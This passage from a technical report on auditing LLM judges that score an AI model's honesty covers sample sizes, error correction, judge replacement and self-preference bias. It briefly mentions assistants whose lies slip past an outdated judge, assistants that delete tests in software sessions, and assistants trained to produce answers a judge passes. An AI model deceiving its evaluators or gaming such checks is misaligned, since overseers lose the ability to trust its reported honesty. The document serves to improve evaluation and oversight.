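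None of this detects an unchanged judge that has fallen behind. If the judge marks down true statements about recent events, the quality alarm may sound without the anchor alarm, and the rule will attribute the problem to the product. If the judge starts to miss the assistant's lies, its scores will stay level or rise, and neither alarm will sound. Li warns that the human labels on the anchors can go out of date if the standard changes, and suggests relabelling them periodically, but new labels on old answers can't show how well the judge scores new ones.

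### Auditing fresh answers

For each new version of the assistant, the laboratory should draw its audit sample from all the answers the judge has scored, including those it passed. Flagged answers alone can't show how many dishonest answers the judge missed, even though they contain most of the known dishonesty. Suppose the judge flags 125 of 1,000 answers and experts confirm that 80 of those are dishonest. The 875 answers it passed might contain 20 dishonest answers or 200. The judge's sensitivity would be 80% in the first case and 29% in the second.

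The experts should label the answers without seeing the judge's verdict, which could influence them. They should also not know which model version wrote each answer, so it helps to mix in some answers from earlier versions. They need the reference material the judge may lack, such as the current law or the full log of a software session.

An overall error rate can hide a failure in one area, so the laboratory should also calculate sensitivity and specificity by topic and difficulty. The obvious groups to check are answers about recent events, problems the judge cannot solve and long sessions. But small groups give imprecise estimates. With 30 dishonest answers in a group, a sensitivity near 90% is uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way.

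The laboratory should set its failure limits before it sees the new scores. Otherwise it will easily find reasons to trust the judge when scores improve and doubt it when they fall. For example, it might decide to stop publishing uncorrected scores if sensitivity is below 80% or specificity is below 93%, and to collect more labels if the uncertainty range includes either limit. The specificity limit has to be tighter when dishonesty is rare, because a small rise in false alarms can then outweigh a real change in the assistant. Frequent audits, like anchor checks, also need protection against errors from repeated testing.

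Overall agreement with the experts is a poor threshold for deciding whether a judge has failed. If 10% of answers are dishonest, a judge that passes every answer will agree with the experts 90% of the time, although it catches no dishonest answers and so has zero sensitivity. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge agrees with the reference labels on 85% of each model's outputs, its raw scores could be off by up to 15 points in either direction. Two models would then have to differ by more than 30 points before the judge was certain to rank them correctly. They calculate that agreement would have to exceed 99% to guarantee correct rankings of leading models, which differ by only small amounts.

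### How many labels an audit needs

Suppose the laboratory expects a sensitivity of about 0.90 and wants to estimate it to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. The usual approximation for the number of truly dishonest answers it needs is:

n = 1.96² × Se(1 − Se) / d² = 3.84 × 0.90 × 0.10 / 0.05² ≈ 138

Se is the expected sensitivity and d is the margin of error. If 10% of the assistant's answers are dishonest, the experts will have to label about 1,380 random answers to find 138 dishonest ones. If only 2% are dishonest, they will have to label about 6,900. In the 10% case, the 1,380 answers will also include about 1,240 honest ones, enough to estimate a specificity of 0.95 to within about 1.2 percentage points.

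Two audits of this size would not reliably detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 85%. Each estimate has its own error, so the margin of error on the difference between them is about 7 points. To detect it reliably, the laboratory would have to write more questions than the 1,000 it has, because several answers to one question tend to share the same mistakes and so provide less information than answers to separate questions.

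The judge's verdicts can reduce the number of answers that experts need to label. Suppose the laboratory has 20,000 answers, and the judge gives each one a verdict and a suspicion score. The experts can use these to group the answers, label a different share of each group, and weight the results to correct for the unequal shares. The numbers below are invented.

| Judge's verdict | Answers | Labelled | Found dishonest | Answers each label stands for | Estimated dishonest answers |
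|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,700 | 90 | 60 | 30 | 1,800 |
| Passed with doubt | 1,300 | 130 | 16 | 10 | 160 |
| Passed confidently | 16,000 | 400 | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 20,000 | 620 | 77 | | 2,000 |

The weighted estimate of sensitivity is 1,800 out of 2,000, or 90%, with a margin of error of about 5 points. This estimate required 620 labels instead of 1,380. Without the weights, the estimate would be 60 out of 77, or 78%, because the experts labelled a larger share of the doubtful passes than of the flagged answers.

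Most of the reduction in labels comes from the suspicion score. If the laboratory could only separate flagged answers from passed ones, the best split would still take about 1,230 labels, because the missed lies would be scattered among 17,300 passed answers. Splitting by verdict helps far more for estimating how often the assistant is dishonest. In this example, it would take just over a quarter as many labels as a random sample to reach the same precision.

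The judge's confident passes need special care because an obsolete judge may confidently pass a new kind of lie. The one dishonest answer that experts found in the sample of these passes represents 40 among all of them. If the experts had found three, the estimated sensitivity would have dropped to 87%. A laboratory that skipped this group to save 400 labels would not learn which lies the judge was confidently passing.

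### Correcting many verdicts with a few labels

The labels from an audit can also correct the judge's overall score. One method, prediction-powered inference, measures the judge's average error on the labelled answers and subtracts it from the average verdict on the rest. Suppose the judge flags 13.5% of the 20,000 answers. Experts label a random 400 and find 42 dishonest ones (10.5%), while the judge flagged 56 of the same 400 (14%). The judge overcounted by 3.5 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 10%.

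This correction doesn't use sensitivity or specificity, but the labelled answers have to represent the answers under test. According to *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, the correction becomes biased when the share of correct answers differs between the two sets. Reusing the first version's labels could hide the change the laboratory wants to measure. Labelling a random sample of the current version's answers avoids this.

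A refined version of the method gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they follow the labels poorly. Dorner and colleagues show that its gain over using the labels alone is at most:

1 / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the reference labels. A gain of 2 means that 400 labels combined with the judge's verdicts give as precise an estimate as 800 labels alone. The next table applies the formula to the judges in the earlier worked cases and to a case where dishonesty is rare.

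| Case | Honest answers | Judge's agreement with labels | ρ² | What 400 labels are worth, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge (sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.95) | 90% | 94.5% | 0.56 | 900 |
| Specificity falls to 0.88 | 90% | 88.2% | 0.34 | 610 |
| Dishonesty rises, sensitivity falls to 0.55 | 84% | 88.6% | 0.30 | 570 |
| Original judge, rare dishonesty | 98% | 94.9% | 0.23 | 520 |

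Even the original judge only slightly more than doubles the value of the labels, and an obsolete judge adds much less. Running it on another million answers would not help, because the limit holds even with unlimited verdicts.

A judge can also be too weak to justify the human labels needed to estimate its error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* compares correcting a judge's results using these estimates with using the same number of human labels to measure the model directly. On Chatbot Arena comparisons, direct measurement was more precise than correcting any of the seven judges tested, though stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, where judging is easier, even GPT-4.1-mini could be worth using.

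### When the judge is no better than the assistant

Dorner and colleagues' main theorem puts a limit on the help an outdated judge can give. Let b be the share of the assistant's outputs that are truly good, and let AG be the share of outputs on which the judge agrees with the reference label. If 0.5 ≤ AG ≤ b, then:

ρ² ≤ 0.5, so 1 / (1 − ρ²) ≤ 2

No correction that the theorem covers can then cut the number of labels needed by more than half. If the laboratory needs 1,000 labels without the judge, it needs at least 500 with it.

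A judge that approves everything agrees with the labels exactly when the output is good, so its agreement is b. A judge with agreement of b or less is therefore right no more often than one that approves everything. It may still catch some bad outputs, but it makes so many mistakes on good ones that its verdicts can't replace many labels.

For a classification task with two possible answers, b is the assistant's accuracy and AG is the judge's accuracy, so the theorem applies once the assistant is as accurate as the judge. It can apply much sooner when the judge is evaluating honesty. If 98% of the assistant's answers are honest, the theorem applies even to a judge that agrees with the experts on 95% of them, because AG is lower than b.

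The proof also assumes that labels and verdicts are binary, that the labelled outputs are a random sample from the same source as the rest, and that the estimate is unbiased. It further assumes that the correction method treats the judge as a black box and does not model which prompts cause its errors. Dorner and colleagues have a similar result for judges that give probabilities, but it covers only prediction-powered inference, not every unbiased method.

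In their experiments, the gains usually stayed below two, even for judges stronger than the models they assessed. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, gains with binary verdicts stayed below two except when leading models of 2024 judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. When GPT-4 judged MT-Bench, the gain approached two for some models but never reached it. Newer judges may do better on these old answers, but the theorem doesn't depend on the generation of model.

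Uncorrected scores can even reverse the true order. Suppose the judge gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. One version of the assistant gets the same 80 right plus five more, and the next gets those 80 plus ten more. Scored against the judge's answers, the first version gets 95 marks, 80 for the questions both got right and 15 for those both got wrong, while the better version gets only 90. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always happens in two-answer tasks when every model gets right everything the judge does. Correction restores the right order with enough labels, but in this situation the judge's verdicts add little, helping at most as much as 12.5% more labels would.

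A judge can save more labels than the limit allows if checking is much easier than doing, as with a program that fails a test, because the judge can then be more reliable than the assistant. For a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the assistant, Dorner and colleagues give a limit of four instead of two. A judge may also remain stronger than the assistant in some subjects, and the laboratory could use it only for those. This didn't help much on MMLU, where GPT-4 judged a stronger Claude model and the gain was below two in all 57 subjects.

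Shen and colleagues instead accept a little bias in return for less random error. Their method uses the labels to calculate a plausible range for each of the judge's error rates and keeps the estimate within it. The version that doesn't group answers had a mean squared error up to about 9% lower than other methods that don't group them. The gains were largest when labels were scarcest, but the method still needs fresh labels.

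### When experts can't supply reliable labels

The calculations so far treat the experts' labels as correct, but correct labels can be hard to get. In *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) had specialists write 413 business problems and grade long answers from six leading models, with two specialists independently grading each answer. When the two graders ranked the answers by preference, their rank correlation was only 0.34, which corresponds to agreement on about two-thirds of pairs if there are no ties. The correlation rose to 0.43 when they used a detailed checklist.

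The specialists' averages were much steadier than their individual judgements. Arnal and colleagues found that a typical sample of 100 questions was enough to separate each model from the next in the ranking. Averaging works when experts make different mistakes, but not when the same persuasive bluff fools them all. Expert grading is also slow. Each specialist took about five hours to grade six answers, so at that rate one expert would need about 1,150 hours to label the audit's 1,380 answers.

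Even occasional labelling errors can make a good judge look obsolete. Suppose experts identify all 100 dishonest answers in a set of 1,000 but also mark 18 of the 900 honest ones as dishonest. A judge that catches 90 of the real lies and flags one of the 18 will appear to have a sensitivity of 91 out of 118, or 77%, when the true figure is 90%. But if the experts and the judge miss the same lies, the audit will count those answers as honest and overstate the judge's sensitivity.

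Labels from another model carry a high risk of repeating the judge's mistakes. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a set of 54 code-quality cases. Human experts scored only 15 of them, and a model calibrated on their scores labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement with that model. If the laboratory did the same with a model from its judge's own family, both models might overlook the same problems, and the audit would miss them.

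Narrower questions can make expert labels more reliable. An expert who can't decide whether a 200-line proof is correct may still notice that the assistant claimed to have checked a case it never examined. For software, the laboratory can run the code and search the log for deleted tests. It can also plant known lies, though these may be cruder than real ones.

Experts will be unable to label some answers with confidence, and the laboratory shouldn't force a label on these or drop them. Suppose experts confirm 138 dishonest answers, of which the judge caught 124, and cannot decide about another 30, of which it flagged 5 and passed 25. If the 25 it passed were all lies and the 5 it flagged were honest, the judge's sensitivity would be 124 out of 163, or 76%. If only the 5 it flagged were lies, its sensitivity would be 129 out of 143, or 90%. With a failure limit of 80%, the laboratory can't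 say whether the judge has passed, and labelling more answers of the same kind would not settle the question. The laboratory could report honesty only for the kinds of answers that experts can label, and state how many answers it left out.

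## What changes when the judge is replaced

If an audit shows that the fixed judge no longer works, the obvious remedy is to switch to the latest release of the same model. The new version will know about more recent events and will probably follow harder arguments. Evaluators may also expect it to be stricter, because it should notice mistakes that the old judge missed. If so, the laboratory would expect a few more flags after the switch and would keep adding results to the same chart.

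### Stricter or more lenient

Zhang and Yang tested this expectation by having old and new versions of a judge score the same 348 research proposals. The proposals come from papers submitted to machine-learning conferences between 2022 and 2026, so human reviewers had already scored them and listed their flaws. Zhang and Yang preregistered the main tests, fixing the prompts and the analysis before any judge produced scores for those tests. They compared three pairs of open-weight models and later added two pairs of hosted ones. Sunkavalli ran a similar preregistered comparison of five hosted pairs on 977 Portuguese essays marked out of 1,000.

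The table shows how the average score changed in each case, with changes for proposals in standard deviations (SD). If scores follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.3 SD moves a proposal from the middle of the ranking to about the 62nd percentile.

| Old and new judge | Material | Newer judge was | By |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 | Proposals | more lenient | 0.33 SD |
| Gemma 3 and 4 | Proposals | stricter, perhaps by chance | 0.11 SD |
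| Mistral-Small 3.1 and 3.2 | Proposals | more lenient | 0.45 SD |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | Proposals | stricter | 0.73 SD |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro | 48 proposals | more lenient | 0.42 SD |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 | Essays | more lenient | 45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 | Essays | stricter | 133 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | Essays | stricter | 19 points |
| Nova Lite and Nova 2 Lite | Essays | more lenient | 125 points |
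| Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick | Essays | stricter | 71 points |

Five of the ten replacements were more lenient and five were stricter, so knowing that a judge is newer doesn't help predict which it will be. Sonnet became more lenient in one update and stricter in the next, when its scores fell by 13% of the full scale. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two equally good year groups would have recorded a steep decline in writing.

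Ten pairs are too few to estimate the size of a typical shift, and they mix different kinds of replacement. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, is a more capable tier than V4 Flash, not a later release. For the hosted models, some of the change could also come from the software that serves them.

The shift also depends on what the judge is scoring. Zhang and Yang repeated the test on 48 pieces of Python code, half of them with a planted bug. Qwen's average barely moved (0.08 SD, within the range of chance), while the new Mistral was more lenient by 0.79 SD. Sunkavalli found that some judges changed severity when they gave the same essays one overall score instead of five separate ones.

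None of these studies replaced a judge of honesty or harm, so the size and direction of any shift in verdicts about values are unknown. The shift could be smaller than in these studies if the judge only has to check something narrow, such as whether the assistant named a source that doesn't exist. It could also be larger, because developers deliberately change how their models treat sensitive requests and have no comparable reason to change how the models grade student essays. For example, OpenAI moved from refusals to safe completions between o3 and GPT-5, and a judge trained under the new policy might apply some of it when judging other models.

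### More accurate or not

A newer judge could be worth having even if its scores don't match the old ones, provided they are more accurate. Yang and colleagues compared two ways of upgrading a judge on four sets of human-labelled answers. One was to use a larger Qwen3 model, going from 1.7 billion parameters to 32 billion. The other was to follow the releases of a hosted model, from MiniMax M2 to M2.7.

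Moving from the 1.7-billion-parameter judge to the 4-billion-parameter one raised accuracy from 46% to 62% on LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs designed to mislead judges, and also produced a gain on Chatbot Arena votes. No other step between neighbouring models made a statistically reliable difference after correction for 18 comparisons. On PandaLM, a set of 894 more ordinary pairs, the 32-billion-parameter judge scored 76.9%, slightly below the smallest judge's 77.9%. Neighbouring MiniMax releases differed by at most 2.2 percentage points on any set of pairs, and none of the nine tests was significant even without the correction. Small gains could still exist, since a few hundred pairs are too few to reliably detect a one-point difference, but a laboratory can't assume the next release will be a noticeably better judge.

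Over longer periods, judges have clearly improved at hard questions, and GPT-5.4 did much better on JudgeBench than GPT-4o. But a judge can improve at these while its position bias gets worse. Norman and colleagues measured this bias by showing each pair of answers in both orders and recording how far the win rate of the answer shown first was from one half. The bias was 0.045 for GPT-4o and 0.083 for GPT-5.4. Checking that a new judge gives the same verdict twice won't expose position bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, was highly repeatable but had a position bias of 0.125.

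A new judge can also be more accurate by one measure and less accurate by another. Sonnet 4.6's ranking of Sunkavalli's essays was slightly closer to the human ranking than Sonnet 4.5's (a correlation of 0.53 instead of 0.51), but its marks were much further from the human marks (a typical error of 243 points instead of 170). The human marks are a rough standard because they came from websites where students submit practice essays. Still, someone choosing a judge by correlation would pick Sonnet 4.6, even though Sonnet 4.5 would be better for working out how many students had passed.

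### Level, order and resolution

Zhang and Yang distinguish three changes that a single average would mix together. They describe a judge's score for an item x as:

s(x) = g(w · z(x) + b)

Here z(x) lists the judge's assessments of the item on separate criteria, such as soundness and novelty. The weights w determine how much each criterion counts, b raises or lowers every total by the same amount, and g turns the total into the score the judge reports. Nobody can observe these quantities directly, so Zhang and Yang use the pattern of scores to infer which has changed.

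A change in b, called a change of origin, shifts every item's score by about the same amount and leaves the order unchanged. Qwen came closest to this. Its new version was more lenient on weak, middling and strong proposals, by 0.23, 0.37 and 0.41 SD respectively.

A change in the weights w can reverse the order of two items. Suppose one proposal scores 8 for soundness and 4 for novelty, while another scores 5 and 8. The first wins by 6.8 to 5.9 if the judge gives soundness 70% of the weight and novelty 30%, but loses by 5.6 to 6.8 if soundness gets only 40% and novelty 60%. If the judge scores dishonesty, the weights might shift between invented sources and misleading omissions.

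The Gemma judges showed this kind of change. The new version was stricter than the old by 0.80 SD on the third of proposals that human reviewers rated lowest, but more lenient by 0.20 SD on the middle third and by 0.43 SD on the best. These differences nearly cancelled, so Gemma's average score moved by only 0.11 SD and hid the change. The new version was also the better judge, because its scores correlated at 0.59 with the reviewers' ratings of soundness, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five open-weight judges. A replacement can therefore be more accurate and still produce scores that aren't comparable with earlier ones.

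If g becomes almost flat, very different totals produce the same score. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave the same score to 93% of the proposals outside the anchor set, so 86% of all pairs were tied. If a funder had selected the top 30% by score, switching to the new version would have changed 59% of the selection.

Some of that turnover is noise. When Zhang and Yang ran Mistral-Small 3.1 twice on the same proposals, 38% of its top 30% changed. They attribute about 14 percentage points of the turnover between versions to the replacement rather than to this noise, compared with 12 points for Qwen and 35 for Gemma. The Mistral figure also depends heavily on how the analysis breaks ties, because so many scores are tied. A later comparison in the paper gives a lower turnover, so the 93% figure is more reliable evidence of a problem.

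The new Mistral's explanations would not have revealed the problem. It wrote a different, relevant justification for each proposal, and when asked only to list defects, it found more in flawed proposals than in sound ones. It failed when it had to turn its assessment into a number. The failure persisted at three temperature settings, but the same judge used a normal range of scores on code. An evaluator therefore has to test a new judge with the same prompt and the same kind of material it will be used on.

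A yes-or-no judge can fail in similar ways, though this is an inference from the scoring experiments. If its threshold becomes stricter, sensitivity rises and specificity falls. For example, if 10% of answers are dishonest, replacing the original judge in the worked cases (sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.95) with a stricter one (sensitivity 0.95, specificity 0.88) raises the flagged rate on the same answers from 13.5% to 20.3%. A judge with no resolution would flag honest and dishonest answers equally often, or pass nearly everything.

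### Why identical facts did not close the gap

The two versions might disagree only because the newer one knows more. If so, giving both the same information should bring their scores closer together. Zhang and Yang tried this with the Qwen and Gemma pairs by adding a packet of five or six neutral facts about each proposal, such as which datasets it planned to use. The control packet had the same format but contained general facts about the research area that gave no information about the proposal.

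| | Qwen gap | Gemma gap |
|---|---|---|
| No packet | 0.32 SD | 0.26 SD |
| Relevant facts | 0.24 SD | 0.23 SD |
| Uninformative facts | 0.15 SD | 0.15 SD |

The uninformative packets reduced the gap at least as much as the relevant ones, and the difference between them could be due to chance. Any effect the packets had came from adding text in that format, not from its content. The result rules out a large average benefit from the relevant facts, but not a small one.

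Zhang and Yang also gave the judges short lists of defects based on the human reviews. The lists seemed to help at first, particularly with Qwen, but the effect did not appear when they repeated the test on the Mistral pair. Incorrect lists also misled one Qwen version more than the other. When sound proposals came with defects copied from a different proposal, Qwen 3.5 lowered its score by 0.95 points on average and Qwen 3.6 by 0.30.

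There is some evidence that knowledge played a part. Qwen 3.6 could identify 29% of the proposals it was tested on, compared with 12% for Qwen 3.5, and the gap between versions was larger on the proposals Qwen 3.6 recognised. Those proposals were also older and had better reviews, so recognition may not be the cause of the larger gap.

The packets also missed most of the flaws that reviewers had found. The neutral facts covered only about 5% of them, and the defect lists covered 29%. A fact about datasets can't settle whether an argument is sound. Evidence that includes dates can still correct a judge that doesn't know a law has changed, but it probably won't make two judges agree about a matter of degree, such as whether an answer was evasive enough to count as dishonest. The study didn't test evidence written by experts.

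### Why correcting the average did not restore the order

If a new judge scores everything 0.3 points higher, an evaluator can subtract 0.3. For a change that also stretches or compresses the scale, the usual correction is a straight line:

new score ≈ γ × old score + δ

The evaluator estimates γ and δ from items that both judges have scored. Zhang and Yang fitted this line on 24 anchors and required it to explain at least two-thirds of the average gap on other proposals. The line did not meet this requirement for either Qwen or Gemma. The old Gemma had scored all its anchors between 6 and 8, too narrow a range to estimate a slope, and the fitted line made the average gap more than ten times as large.

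A more varied sample helped with one of the pairs. When Zhang and Yang fitted the line on 80 random proposals, it typically removed 81% of Qwen's average gap. For Gemma, it still failed the two-thirds requirement in 77% of attempts.

Even a line fitted on all 220 proposals in the test pool removed less than 8% of the variation in the gap from one proposal to the next, because it uses only the old score. If the old judge gave two proposals a 6 and the new judge gives one a 5 and the other an 8, any such formula must turn both 6s into the same number, so it can't match both new scores. If the new judge reverses the order of two proposals, a formula that always maps higher scores to higher scores can't reproduce that either. In Mistral's case, almost every old score would map to the same new one.

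On Sunkavalli's essays, a correction worked well within these limits. Calibrating Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 separately on 100 human-marked essays reduced the false 133-point decline to almost nothing on average, with a typical error of about 7 points in any one attempt. A school could then report its overall average with some confidence.

Individual students would fare worse. At a threshold of 600 points, Nova Lite, one of the most severe judges, wrongly failed 56% of all essays. Calibration reduced this to 10%, but the corrected judge also wrongly passed 16%, so it still got about a quarter of the decisions wrong. Like the school, a laboratory that wants only the overall rate of dishonesty is less affected by these individual errors. They matter more if it also uses the judge to pick out particular answers to investigate.

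### Testing a replacement before using it

Zhang and Yang propose testing the new judge with about 200 calls on anchors before it scores anything important. The anchors must include items known to be sound and others known to be flawed. The evaluator asks the questions in the table from top to bottom and stops at the first warning sign.

| Question | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Do the scores still discriminate? | Over half the scores are identical, or sound and flawed items differ by less than 0.30 SD | Withhold the new judge |
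| Has the order changed? | The two judges agree on the order less than each agrees with itself on a repeat | Rescore with the new judge, or keep the old one |
| Has the level moved? | Over 10% of accept-or-reject decisions differ | Calibrate on the anchors |

Zhang and Yang describe the test as a proposal. They chose its thresholds by convention and wrote them down formally after much of the data existed, so success on the original three pairs is not independent evidence that the test works. They then froze two of the thresholds, one for the separation between sound and flawed items and one for changed decisions, and applied them to the GPT and DeepSeek pairs. In both cases, the test indicated that the judge worked but needed calibration.

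On the GPT pair, a larger sample of 220 proposals supported this diagnosis, but accept-or-reject decisions differed on 33% of them, compared with 12.5% of the anchors. Calibration reduced the disagreement on the larger sample to 19%. The anchors had understated the change for the GPT pair and overstated it for Gemma, so they are better for identifying the kind of problem than for measuring its size.

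The question about order was not one of the frozen rules, and it may be too sensitive. Zhang and Yang report repeated anchor runs for four pairs, and all four would trigger the warning. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had a rank agreement of 0.85 with each other, compared with 0.89 and 0.92 between repeated runs of the same model. An evaluator who followed the table literally would rescore after the GPT upgrade, even though the paper recommends calibration. A workable version would need to specify how much reordering is tolerable, which depends on whether the evaluator needs individual verdicts or only an average.

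The first warning sign would also give a false alarm for a yes-or-no judge. With equal numbers of honest and dishonest anchors, the original judge in the worked cases would pass 52.5% of them, so over half its verdicts would be identical even though it worked well. The laboratory could check sensitivity and specificity on the anchors instead. It should also choose the anchors by type, since a small random sample might contain no dishonest answers. When Zhang and Yang drew eight anchors at random, they could not compare sound and flawed proposals in 62% of draws. About 24 well-chosen anchors were usually enough for judges that still worked.

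A simpler check is enough to catch a change in severity. Sunkavalli used a paired test on 20 essays, comparing the marks that two versions gave each one. He estimated by resampling that this would detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point change in Opus would take about 100 essays. The test works well for flagging changes in routine anchor monitoring, but it would miss a change that raised some scores and lowered others by equal amounts.

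A new judge that passes either test still needs an audit on fresh answers.

### When the judge and the assistant are related

The new judge may also be more closely related to the assistant than the old one was. A laboratory that builds its own models might use its newest one as the judge, and outside evaluators often have only a few leading model families to choose from. The evidence that models favour their own answers is now much stronger than in the early experiments by Zheng and colleagues.

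Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question without knowing who wrote them. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model might rank its own answer first because it really is the best, so the study compared judges on the same answer:

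bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. Revealing the models' names slightly reduced this bias, so hiding the names is not a solution. The bias was smaller in simulated consultations with patients, between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

This measure compares a judge with other judges, not with doctors, so it doesn't show which ranking was right. A judge may also prefer its own wrong answer because it can't tell that the answer is wrong. To control for this, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes checking whether a judge favours its own poor answer more often than a similarly poor answer from an equally capable model, and counting only the excess as self-preference.

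Judges can also favor answers from other models in their own family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, compared judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families, none of which judged its own answers. Counting ties as half a win, Yi's answers won 49.7% of comparisons when a Yi model was the judge and 42.1% when the judges came from the other families. All four families did better with a judge from their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

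Estimates of a judge's bias toward its own family depend heavily on whether they account for answer quality. The Yi judge was generous to its own family, whose answers were the weakest of the four, but it could look fair because it supported them about as much as the others. Qwen's answers were the strongest, so ignoring quality made the Qwen judge look far more biased than it was. Adding human raters' labels to the analysis did not reduce the family effect, although the raters often disagreed with each other.

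Familiar wording seems to explain part of the advantage. On average, the judge gave tokens in its own family's answers about twice the probability it gave tokens in other families' answers. Accounting for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, but Awuni and colleagues caution that the reduction doesn't prove familiarity was the cause. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that some self-preference remained on coding and health tasks even among the answers most predictable to the judges. Self-preference was also stronger when a judge correctly identified an answer as its own.

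Studies differ on which judges favour models from their own family. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges did so after accounting for quality, but that Llama and Mistral judges did not. Awuni and colleagues found the bias in Llama too, though it was the smallest of the four they measured. The two studies used different versions of the models, and a bias measured in one release may not appear in the next.

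Most of this evidence concerns the quality of answers. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child-safety risks, comes closer to a judgement about values. Its judges were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. After accounting for how strict each judge was and how often each model failed, the analysis found that each judge was modestly less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from a model in the judge's own family. A laboratory should worry about this bias because a related judge would make its assistant look safer.

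Training can create a similar connection even when the judge and the assistant come from different model families. *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, Dietz's position paper about search systems, argues that a judge loses its independence if the systems it evaluates use the same prompts or learned from the same training signals. If the laboratory trained its assistant on the new judge's verdicts, the assistant may have learned to produce answers that this judge passes. The judge's scores would then partly measure how well the training had worked.

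Replacing the judge could also distort the comparison between versions of the assistant. The old judge may favour the first version's wording, while a new judge from the same model family as the fourth version may favour the fourth's. If the laboratory changes judges between the two versions, the fourth could appear more honest just because the new judge favours its wording. No study has tested this sequence directly, but the laboratory can check for the distortion by having both judges score both versions' answers.

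Choosing a judge from another family reduces this risk but causes a larger break. When Zhang and Yang compared their six open-weight judges across families, the average shifted by up to 1.6 SD, and between 40% and 77% of the top 30% changed. Moving from Qwen 3.6 to Gemma 4, a realistic choice, shifted the average by 0.82 SD.

Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from several families. A panel can dilute one family's bias, but its members often make the same mistakes. Yang and colleagues found that mixed panels gained less from voting than they would have if the judges' errors were independent. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the mix of families altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes compared with a balanced panel. A laboratory that uses a panel therefore has to keep its membership fixed too, and retest the whole panel whenever a provider retires a judge.

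## Keeping, updating or replacing the judge, and joining the scores

Replacing the judge breaks the series of scores, so the laboratory should first look for a less disruptive remedy. If the anchor scores have moved, the laboratory should find the change in the judge and undo it. If they are steady, it should use the fresh audit to decide what to do.

### Acting on the audit

| Audit result | Action | Effect on accuracy | Effect on comparability |
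|---|---|---|---|
| Errors are within the limits and similar for every version | Keep the judge | The known errors remain | None |
| Errors are too large on some tasks only | Restrict the judge to the other tasks | Holds on those tasks, but the rest need another check | Holds if every version's score covers the same tasks |
| The judge lacks facts | Add dated evidence | Better on the affected answers, if the evidence is complete | Breaks until the judge rescores those answers |
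| The judge misapplies the rubric | Revise the prompt | May improve, but new errors can appear elsewhere | Breaks until the revised judge rescores the archive |
| Errors are close to the limits, or the judge will soon be unavailable | Run old and new judges side by side | Labels are still needed to show which is right | Best protected, at twice the number of calls |
| Errors are too large on most tasks | Retire the judge | Depends on the replacement | Breaks until the new judge rescores the archive |

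For tracking a trend, a stable error rate can matter more than a low one. If an assistant is dishonest in 10% of its answers in each of two years, a judge with a steady sensitivity of 80% misses 2 percentage points each year and correctly shows no change. A judge whose sensitivity falls from 95% to 85% misses 0.5 points and then 1.5, so it shows a false fall of one point, even though it is more sensitive than the first judge in both years. The laboratory therefore needs to limit how much the error rates differ between versions, as well as how large they are.

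Restricting the judge to tasks it can still assess reliably takes little work, but it changes what the series measures. Suppose long software sessions make up 30% of the tasks and the judge can no longer assess them reliably. The assistant is dishonest in 20% of these sessions and 6% of everything else, or 10.2% overall. If the laboratory drops the sessions from the newest version's score only, dishonesty appears to fall from 10.2% to 6%, so it has to recalculate the earlier scores without them too. Experts or another judge should still check the sessions, because new kinds of dishonesty may appear there first.

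The laboratory can attach an evidence packet only to the questions that need one and leave the other prompts unchanged. The judge then has to rescore only the answers to those questions, and the rest of the series stays the same. Attaching packets to every question would be risky, because even uninformative packets changed the scores in Zhang and Yang's experiments.

### Revising the prompt

When the judge has the necessary knowledge but applies the rubric badly, a better prompt may be enough. Kleinkop and colleagues designed PromptOps to revise prompts automatically. A controller triggers a revision either on a fixed schedule or when the gap between the judge's scores and human scores grows too large. A dispatcher then picks a revision method, a sample selector chooses the labelled cases to learn from, and an optimiser writes the new prompt. The five methods they tried change the instructions,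 the rubric or the worked examples.

The test of PromptOps used FairBotBench, a set of 600 German and English shopping conversations that people had rated for bias, toxicity and personalisation. It therefore concerns a model's behaviour, while most experiments on ageing judges concern correctness or quality. GPT-5.4-nano and Gemma 4 each scored streams of 500 conversation turns on a five-point scale. The mix of high and low scores changed abruptly after turn 214. PromptOps could revise the prompt after turns 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417.

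The table shows how much four of the configurations reduced the judge's error compared with keeping the original prompt. A negative number means the revised prompt did worse. The figures are medians from three streams that began with low-scoring conversations.

| Judge and method | Just before the shift | Just after | After the next revision | After the last revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano, rewritten rubric | 54.3% | −8.4% | −3.9% | 31.8% |
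| GPT-5.4-nano, new instructions, then new examples | 50.6% | 20.5% | 25.9% | 27.0% |
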